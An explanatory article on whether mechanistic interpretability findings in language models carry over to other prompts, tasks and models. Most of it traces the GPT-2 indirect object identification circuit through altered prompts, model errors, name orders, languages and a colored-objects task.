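# How far interpretability findings from one task carry over to other behavior

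## What it means for an interpretability finding to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Most of this research concerns language models, which take in text and give a score to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers in such a model automatically, so engineers can't look up what any one of them is for. Researchers usually start with a narrow task, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and search for the parts of the network that produce the answer.

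That narrow task, together with its set of prompts, is the *discovery task*. A *transfer test* checks the same parts of the model on other inputs or other tasks. Once a paper has named "the circuit for X" or "the head that does Y", people repeat the name without the prompts that led to it, and readers take the finding as a fact about the model in general. It may be, but showing that requires a transfer test.

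### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that suits interpretability work. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds to that vector. The running total, called the *residual stream*, is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing of its own. A final step converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

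Two kinds of component read from the stream and add to it. An *attention head* moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) block* passes the stream at each position separately through a bank of neurons and adds the result back. In "The Colosseum is in", the model predicts the next token from the position of "in". MLP blocks can't move information between positions, so attention heads must carry information about the Colosseum to the position of "in".

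Because all the components' outputs are added into one sum, a researcher can remove or swap one component's contribution and leave the rest of the model running. The shared sum also makes it uncertain whether a finding will carry over, because every later component can use what a head has added. The head may therefore affect one set of components on sentences about landmarks and a different set on computer code.

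### Assigning responsibility on one prompt

*Ablation* is the bluntest tool. A researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one head's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, and measures how far the logit for "Rome" falls. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for the network. With either replacement, the result is hard to interpret, because the logit falls if the head matters for English sentences, for the Colosseum, or for stating locations.

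*Activation patching* isolates one of them. It goes like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save what every component outputs.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved Louvre value.
4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", then repeat for the next component.

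The usual measure is the *logit difference*, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". If the patch pushes the answer toward Paris, the component carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. The method doesn't detect components that respond identically to both prompts, including any that register that the text is English. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead identifies components that handle language. As Heimersheim and Nanda state, patching therefore supports no conclusion about behavior outside the prompts used.

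Patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is *necessary* for the behavior, while patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore it. The two tests can disagree. If a third component needs input from heads A and B together, removing either head breaks the behavior, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If A and B instead do the same job in parallel, restoring either one brings the behavior back, but removing only one doesn't break it. Real models contain backup heads that become active only when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A component can therefore seem minor when it is removed, even if it normally produces most of the effect on its discovery task.

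Patching is also slow. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 32,491 connections between components by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. *Attribution* methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients. A gradient is a slope: how fast the model's error changes when one internal value moves slightly. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores a connection as

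(z′ − z) · ∇L

where z is the connection's value on the clean prompt, z′ its value on the corrupted prompt, and ∇L the slope of the error at the receiving component. The estimate goes wrong where the slope happens to be flat at the clean prompt although a larger change would matter a great deal. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), averages the slope over several points on the line between the two inputs; they used five.

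On Hanna and colleagues' six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG did as well as EAP or better. It also did best on average among the circuit-finding methods compared in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of four tasks and five models. EAP-IG is still an approximation. On one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, circuits found by exact patching reproduced over 80% of the model's behavior, while those found by attribution leveled off near 60%. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that each clean prompt also still needs an aligned corrupted partner, which is probably one reason discovery tasks so often consist of sentences from a template.

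### Circuits and faithfulness

A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections, running from input to output, that researchers hold responsible for a behavior. To check one, they keep the circuit intact, ablate everything else, and see how much of the behavior survives. Mueller and colleagues define this *faithfulness* as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of behavior, usually the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with the rest of the model ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. Scores above 1 occur when the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer.

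In an invented example, a researcher takes a circuit for naming the city a landmark is in and runs it, unchanged, on prompts that ask for the language of a country. Ablating a component here means giving it the value it has on the corrupted prompt, so the fully ablated model prefers the wrong answer.

| Invented task | Full model, m(G) | All ablated, m(∅) | Circuit alone, m(C) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
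| Landmark to city (discovery task) | 4.0 | −4.0 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Country to language (transfer test) | 3.0 | −3.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

On the discovery task the circuit does nearly everything the model does. On the other task it still favors the wrong language by 1.8, so 0.2 is a plain failure. (With these symmetrical prompts, the circuit would be indifferent between the two answers at 0.5.)

The language task may still use some or all of these components. For example, it might use all of them plus one more head, and ablating that head would make the score collapse even though the two tasks share most of their components. A researcher can check by adding components back one at a time, or by ablating the landmark circuit in the full model and measuring whether performance on the language task drops. The second experiment tests whether the circuit is necessary for the language task, which f alone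 does not test.

A second measure, *Jaccard overlap*, is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten heads with five in common have an overlap of 5/15, or about 0.33. The measure takes little compute, but it is a poor substitute for running the circuits.

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 small: naming the country a capital belongs to, and naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems"). The circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains its higher score. Across all their pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlated strongly, at 0.86, but mostly because of pairs with very low or very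 high overlap. Overlap predicted little in the middle range, where researchers would most want guidance.

### Five claims that sound alike

"The finding generalizes" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that **the circuit works on reworded prompts**. To test this, a researcher fixes the circuit found on the discovery task and then measures its faithfulness on sentences with a different structure. Putting new names into the old template is a less demanding test. The private test set in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark does this for one task, which guards against circuits that depend on particular words, but it keeps the same sentence pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow variation between prompts while looking for components and wide variation when confirming a circuit, so a study that stops after the narrow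 stage has found only candidate components.

Someone may instead claim that **the same components serve another task**. To test this, the researcher should find a circuit for the second task without using the first circuit as a guide. The overlap between the two circuits gives a first indication of whether the claim holds, and running each circuit on the other's task gives a better one. It also helps to test for specificity, which means that ablating the first circuit harms the second task more than ablating an unrelated circuit does.

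Components shared by two tasks may do different things in each, so a claim that **they play the same role** requires checking what each one reads and what it contributes. For an attention head, this means which tokens it attends to on the new task and which answers its output promotes. *Path patching*, which changes one component's effect on a single later component and leaves its other effects alone, shows whether the head feeds the same kind of component as it did on the original task. A faithfulness score can't establish that the roles match, because it measures only whether the right answer came out.

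The claim that **the role holds on all text** is far stronger. Patching between paired prompts cannot establish it, because ordinary text does not come in pairs. A researcher has to run the model on a large and varied sample of text and check whether the proposed role predicts when the component is active and what errors result from removing it. The sample should include text where the component is moderately active as well as text where it is most active, since a second role may involve only moderate activity.

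The last claim is that **the finding holds in another model**. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what "the same circuit" could mean across two models, given that heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, and proposes five axes along which components might correspond. The match can be functional (they do the same job), developmental (they appear at a similar point in training), positional (they sit at a similar depth), relational (they connect to other components in the same way) or configurational (they occupy a similar region of the model's weight space).

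As a trial, Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from training. The trial covered four model sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in all of these models, after about 2 billion tokens, but their location varied a good deal. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to predictions, so the trial does not settle whether the finding carries over on the functional axis.

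Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that performed a given function changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, the main head for continuing sequences ("Thursday", then "Friday") lost that behavior late in training, just as a head in another layer took it up. For one task, picking the right name to finish a sentence, they also checked the steps of the computation and found that these stayed largely the same over training and across model sizes. So a claim about a specific head can become false as the same model trains further, even while a description of the steps remains accurate. Tigges and colleagues warn that they studied only one model family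 and that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may behave differently.

### How a transfer test can come out

For tests within one model, it helps to keep four results apart.

- **Same parts, same role.** The components matter on the new task and do there what they did before. This is the result people usually have in mind when they say that a finding generalizes.
- **Same parts, different role.** Ablation harms both tasks, but the components attend to different things or feed different recipients. The location carried over and the explanation did not.
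- **Different parts.** The model handles the new task with other components. They may still carry out the same steps, as the replacement heads in Pythia did, so this result counts against a claim about location and leaves the claim about method open.
- **Parts that every task needs.** The components matter on the new task because they matter on nearly all of them.

The last of these is easy to mistake for success. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, the connection from the input to the first MLP block was often crucial, whatever the task. Plain EAP failed badly on subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" leads to "are") partly because it missed that connection. Every pair of tasks they compared had a component overlap of at least about 0.25, yet in most pairs the circuits were close to useless on each other's task. An overlap of 0.25 is thus roughly what unrelated tasks give, at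 least in GPT-2 small. Researchers can check for this by including an unrelated task in the comparison and testing whether the supposedly shared components matter just as much there.

### How good the starting findings are

All of this presumes that the circuit was right about its discovery task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six circuits from the literature through formal statistical tests. Two were synthetic: their designers had built the circuit into the model, so the right answer was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Shi and colleagues set three strict criteria:

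- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt from the task, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the original model's performance.
- *Minimality*: the circuit contains no connection that makes no difference.

The synthetic circuits behaved as they should, which suggests the tests are sound. Of the circuits discovered in toy models, one for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for picking the right name and for choosing a later year, passed none of the three tests. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

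These are demanding standards, and none of the four appeared to be a chance result. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could delete about half the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name circuit, with no real loss of faithfulness. This matters for transfer because if half of a circuit's connections are unnecessary, they make up part of its overlap with another task's circuit.

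Papers can also describe a sound result too strongly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how often this happens. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim, and the method behind it, on a three-step ladder: association, intervention, and counterfactual (what would have happened on this very input had something been different). Patching and ablation count as interventions, while a phrase like "the circuit", which implies that no other exists, counts as a counterfactual claim. By this count, 53.5% of the claims used stronger language than their method supports, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 63%. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%.

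Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, extracted and classified the claims under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all 186 claims again from fixed instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.66 on the strength of the method and 0.56 on the strength of the claim. The second score fell short of the 0.6 target that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Humans checked 43 claims from 12 papers, and 84% of those claims needed no correction.

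The rate also depends heavily on how ordinary words are read. The instructions to the raters classed "encodes" as a top-step claim, yet the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of mere association. When they reclassified the claims whose gap rested only on conventional wording, the rate fell to 47%. They explicitly warn against citing the figure as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. Nor does it measure transfer, because the ladder grades how strong a causal claim is and ignores how many kinds of input the claim covers. Joshi and colleagues report that papers commonly stated findings from a single set of prompts as if they held generally, but they don't count these cases.

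## The indirect object circuit on altered prompts

The circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name at the end of a sentence is one of the most studied in any language model. It is also one of the two GPT-2 circuits that failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the circuit on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The task is called *indirect object identification* because Mary, the recipient, is the indirect object.

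The task used to discover the circuit has 15 sentence templates, each in two name orders, filled with random names, places and objects. In every prompt, the giver's name appears twice and the recipient's once. On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the recipient's name to the giver's 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

### How the circuit picks a name

Wang and colleagues describe the computation as a three-step algorithm:

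1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Sixteen of them, in five groups, do the main work.

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (2) | "went" | first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
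| Duplicate token (3) | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction (4) | second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal, using the mark on "went" |
| S-inhibition (4) | "to" | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover (3) | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit for "Mary" |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John. Of the other ten heads, eight are backups, which copy names when the main name movers are missing, and two are negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.9 (a name mover) is in the tenth layer.

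To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with path patching. They took the replacement values from prompts with the same template but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They then tested each role separately. When they fed a name into a name mover head, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

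The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and the position signal matters more. Patching in the position signal from a prompt with the first two names swapped took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Patching in a signal about unrelated names lowered it only to 2.45.

Some of the heads also kept their roles outside the task, when Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. The two previous token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model did. Two of the three duplicate token heads and two of the four induction heads also ranked near the top for the attention patterns expected of them. The induction heads are an odd case because researchers knew them for continuing repeated text by predicting the token that came next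 last time, whereas in this circuit their output points to the first "John".

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything else was ablated to its average over the three-name prompts. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two would decline together. They did when the heads were a random set or a whole group. But the circuit was incomplete even on the task used to discover it, because a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is most of the original value.

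### Prompts that repeat both names

If both names occur twice, step 2 discards both and step 3 has nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this on the full model by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives Mary the milk. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave a logit difference of 3.64, so the extra text was not the problem. The result confirms that the model relies on repetition to tell the names apart. But it still answered correctly about three times out of four, which the algorithm doesn't explain.

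Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on such prompts as well as the model. They used two variants, named for the number of times the indirect object (IO) appears. Both still open with the trip to the store and end with "John gave a drink to", but they differ in what comes between:

- **DoubleIO** inserts "Mary was happy", so both names occur twice.
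- **TripleIO** inserts that and a further sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice.

On TripleIO, an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name ought to answer "John". These are the average logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
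| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

The model gets worse with each extra "Mary", while the circuit's performance hardly changes. The model is still fairly good on DoubleIO, where a logit difference of 2.118 gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability. But the circuit solves prompts that its supposed algorithm can't, and does so better than the model it is meant to explain.

The last column is Nainani and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, m(C) / m(G). The general formula also subtracts m(∅) from both scores, so the two measures agree only if the fully ablated model scores zero. Its score is probably close to zero here, since averages over unrelated names should do little to favor either "John" or "Mary". No plausible baseline would make the circuit faithful, because the general formula also gives more than 1 whenever the circuit outscores the model and the model outscores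 the baseline. With a baseline of −1.227, for example, TripleIO would score (3.174 + 1.227) / (1.227 + 1.227), or 1.79.

### How the ablation supplies the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to how researchers test circuits. They call the effect *S2 hacking*, where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject's name.

The circuit specifies which heads to keep and also at which word to keep them. Its duplicate token and induction heads stay on only at the second "John", because on the discovery prompts no other name was repeated. On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following effect:

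1. In the full model, the duplicate token heads react to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John", so later heads receive two competing signals.
2. When the researcher runs the circuit alone, the ablation removes the duplicate token heads' output at the second "Mary", so the signal that "Mary" is a repeat disappears.
3. The S-inhibition heads now receive a repetition signal for "John" only, and they steer the name movers away from "John".
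4. The name movers copy the only name left, "Mary".

The researcher has in effect marked "John" as the name to discard before the circuit runs. The same thing happens on TripleIO, however many times "Mary" appears. The problem doesn't show up on base prompts because the second "John" is the only repeated name in them.

The attention patterns fit this account. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6 treat the two repeated names about equally. In the isolated circuit, all four favor "John", and head 8.6 attends to the second "John" more than twice as much as to the second "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favor "John" even in the full model, which probably helps explain why GPT-2 small gets most DoubleIO prompts right.

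### Whether the circuit generalized

Nainani and colleagues next used Wang and colleagues' method to look for circuits specific to the two variants. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new head stood out. The new circuits contain all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections. They add connections from the extra "Mary" tokens into the duplicate token and previous token heads, ten for DoubleIO and twenty for TripleIO. The original connections make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit's 120 and 85% of the TripleIO circuit's 130.

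Adding those connections makes the circuit worse at the task, as a faithful circuit should be when the model itself is worse. The logit differences drop to 1.621 and 0.974, which are 0.77 and 0.79 times the model's.

From all this Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". For the heads, that is a fair reading. The same heads matter on the new prompts, and most of them attend to the same kinds of words as before. (Many of them also take part in a quite different task, naming the color of an object.)

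On TripleIO, the original circuit as a whole has near-perfect accuracy, but its faithfulness is 2.59, which is far from a match with the model. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the circuit transfers successfully.

The 100% overlap in heads also depends on what counts as a part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues counted each head separately at each word, so a duplicate token head working at the second "Mary" is a new part by their count.

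The algorithm fares worst, because the model has to choose which of two repeated names to suppress and the algorithm's three steps don't include that choice. Nainani and colleagues partly explain how the model chooses. They found that it does better on DoubleIO when Mary's name comes first, and that previous token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first. They did not explain the rest of the mechanism, and even their enlarged circuits fall more than 20% short of the model.

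### The object in the sentence

DoubleIO and TripleIO are designed to break the pattern of the discovery prompts, but the circuit also has trouble on prompts that follow that pattern. The three steps don't depend on *what* John gives Mary, so changing the object should make no difference.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the circuit's worst failures. They paired each of 1,000 prompts from the original task with each of 1,000 prompts with unrelated names. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on the first prompt and filled in everything outside it with values from the second. They scored each run by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when the two are identical. The average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64.

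The worst case was the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". The circuit's third choice was "Daniel", a name from the other prompt.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that romantic objects recurred, with a kiss or a necklace in six of the ten worst cases. They report that the pattern was even clearer in earlier runs with a fixed second prompt. They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit stay inactive until such an object appears.

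The ten worst cases only weakly support that idea. Four of them use the same sentence, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, and the four that don't involve romance all involve a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman, while the second prompt contains only men's names. This gender mismatch might explain the failures just as well.

The test is also harsher than the one the circuit was built for, because it scores the whole vocabulary instead of the choice between two names and lets the second prompt bring in a different object and place. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso required the object and place to match, the average divergence fell to 0.59. But the worst case was more than 15 standard deviations above that average, and in such cases the circuit put high probability on the giver's name or a name from the other prompt. The GPT-2 small circuit for choosing a later year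 did better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

The full model's failure rate also depends on the object. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects. Over five random draws of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%.

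These failure rates aren't comparable with the model's 99.3% accuracy in choosing between two names, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and counted anything except the recipient's name as a failure. Even "gave the keys to the landlord" would count as one. They also looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature most closely tied to failure appeared to represent cryptographic keys. Removing it didn't help, and accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

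### Prompts the model gets wrong

A September 2026 study of the model's mistakes gives better evidence about the circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a circuit should explain a model's errors as well as its successes. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 ordinary prompts from the task, and it preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. They then ran several circuits on all 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right, and counted how often each circuit made the same choice as the model.

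The original circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers and 15.2% of its wrong ones. On the other 85% of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right answer, much as it did on TripleIO. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the errors.

The usual score does not reflect this, because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts and barely affect the average. In the same test, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 by the general formula.

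Circuits found by three automatic methods did little better, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. The best of the three needed 6,498 connections, a fifth of the model's total. Zhang and colleagues also compared the errors with right answers that the model had given by equally narrow margins. The original circuit matched 94.9% of those right answers but only 14.8% of the errors, so narrow margins alone don't explain why it failed to reproduce the errors.

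The results depend on the ablation method. When ablation used values from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors but matched fewer of the right answers (91.2%), and its faithfulness fell to 0.644.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the circuit, using an automatic search to restore 63 of the omitted components, each a head at a particular position. The model made 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1% after the repair, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

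Adding a similar number of random components never got above 41.3%, and simply shifting the circuit's output toward the giver's name reached 20.4%. So the restored heads carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

Much of that information concerns the object. One of the prompts was "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which the model completes with "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 errors that the enlarged circuit had newly reproduced, in three experiments:

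- They took the S-inhibition heads' altered signal from the enlarged circuit and patched it into the name movers of the original one. That alone produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.
- They replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". The right answer came back on 107 prompts.
- They repeated the "snack" replacement while holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, and 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

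The object therefore affects which name the circuit's own heads suppress, through inputs that the circuit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which property of a bone matters, and they repaired only this one circuit. Still, their result fits the DoubleIO finding well. In both cases the original heads keep roughly their usual functions, and the circuit goes wrong because it omits some of their inputs.

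### Name order, wording and language

The discovery prompts, treated so far as a single kind, come in two name orders, and the model may process "Mary and John" differently from "John and Mary".

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a sentence that differed only in the order of the names. The same attention heads took part in both, but the sparse autoencoder features passing between them were completely different. When the sentence began with "John and Mary", the model identified Mary as the name after "and". When it began with "Mary and John", that cue no longer identified her, so the model relied on a feature for whoever the text is mainly about.

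That comparison used a single pair of sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison systematically, using ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for every prompt. ACC++ starts from a head that attends from one word to another and splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components. It removes these contributions one at a time, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the *signals* that made the head attend there. Repeating this for the components that sent those signals, and so on back through the model, gives the circuit for that prompt.

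Franco and colleagues traced the circuits used on prompts from 15 templates in both name orders, keeping only prompts the model got right. They then grouped the circuits by how many components and signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording of the template made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they instead formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

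The main difference between the two name orders in GPT-2 small is that name mover head 9.9 receives very different signals, though it copies the recipient's name in both. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to the name with that mark. When the recipient comes first, the recipient's name can't be marked this way, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure in the sentence.

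These descriptions of the signals are tentative. A language model wrote them after looking at text where each signal was strong, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that passed a statistical test. The clusters depend on ACC++ rather than on the descriptions, but ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to send a signal.

If the clusters are real, the indirect object circuit is an average over at least two ways of finding the recipient. Direct transfer tests also suggest that circuits for different variants of the task are not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, and in every pair at least one circuit failed on the other variant's prompts.

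Franco and colleagues found much the same thing across languages. They translated the English task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, as earlier researchers had found with other methods. The circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each name order, by language. This implies that some signals are common to all four languages and others are specific to one.

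Comparing only the lists of heads would not have revealed that second grouping, which seems to follow how closely the languages are related. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mix the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with how much their syntax differs and at 0.88 with how distantly related they are. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, the figures were 0.80 and 0.84. However, four languages make only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive.

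## Whether different tasks share the same circuit

All the prompts so far ask for a name. A circuit that handled every one of them could still work for only one kind of sentence, and the model could contain thousands of such circuits. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the worst case, in which a model solves each task in a different way, so a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They looked for parts of the indirect object circuit in a task unrelated to names, and their result is the best-known evidence that circuits carry over between tasks.

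### From names to colors

In the *Colored Objects* task, the prompt lists three objects with their colors and asks for the color of one of them. For example, if it lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks about the pencil, the answer is "blue". The prompt begins with a solved example, which has its own list of objects, to show that the answer should be a color.

GPT-2 small does poorly at this task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, the next model up, which has 384 attention heads. They first repeated the indirect object analysis on it and found the same groups of heads, except that the negative mover, head 19.1, now helps. It attends to the repeated name and makes that name less likely instead of the correct one. It contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

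Path patching on 1,000 Colored Objects prompts then gave three steps:

1. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that the "pencil" in the question has occurred before.
2. *Content gatherer* heads carry information about the question, above all which object it concerns, to the last position.
3. Mover heads (the name movers of the earlier circuit) attend from the last position to the three colors and copy the one they attend to most.

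Steps 1 and 3 are also part of the indirect object circuit, where mostly the same heads carry them out. When Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, 25 of the resulting 32 heads (78%) were in both circuits. Of the other seven, three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover matter only for names, and three content gatherers matter only for colors.

The model has to avoid the repeated name in one task but find the color of the repeated object in the other, so in the second task the content gatherers direct the movers to that color. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the rate for random guessing among three colors. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

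### Repairing one circuit with the other

That 49.9% is close to the model's normal accuracy of 49.6%. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colors, but it picks the wrong one about half the time. The S-inhibition heads should help here and are active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the solved example, so they don't favor any color. The negative mover attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which is often a sign that a head is idle.

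If these four heads can do their usual job on any list of alternatives, they should help with this task when given the right input. Merullo and colleagues tested this by forcing all four to split their attention equally between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Forcing only the S-inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and forcing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

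The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervention itself specified which colors were wrong. The negative mover lowers the logit of any token it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colors was almost certain to raise accuracy.

The better evidence comes from the mover heads, whose attention Merullo and colleagues did not set. In the indirect object circuit, S-inhibition heads work by changing where the movers attend, so the same should happen with colors. It did:

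- The movers' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right color held steady or rose.
- Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.
- Across the heads that Merullo and colleagues had not forced, the more a head had mattered as a mover beforehand, the more its contribution tended to grow (a rank correlation of 0.69).

One of the S-inhibition heads also affected the output directly, but too little to explain the improvement.

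The repair provides evidence that an overlap count can't, because it tested a prediction about particular heads from one task on another task, where the prediction could easily have failed.

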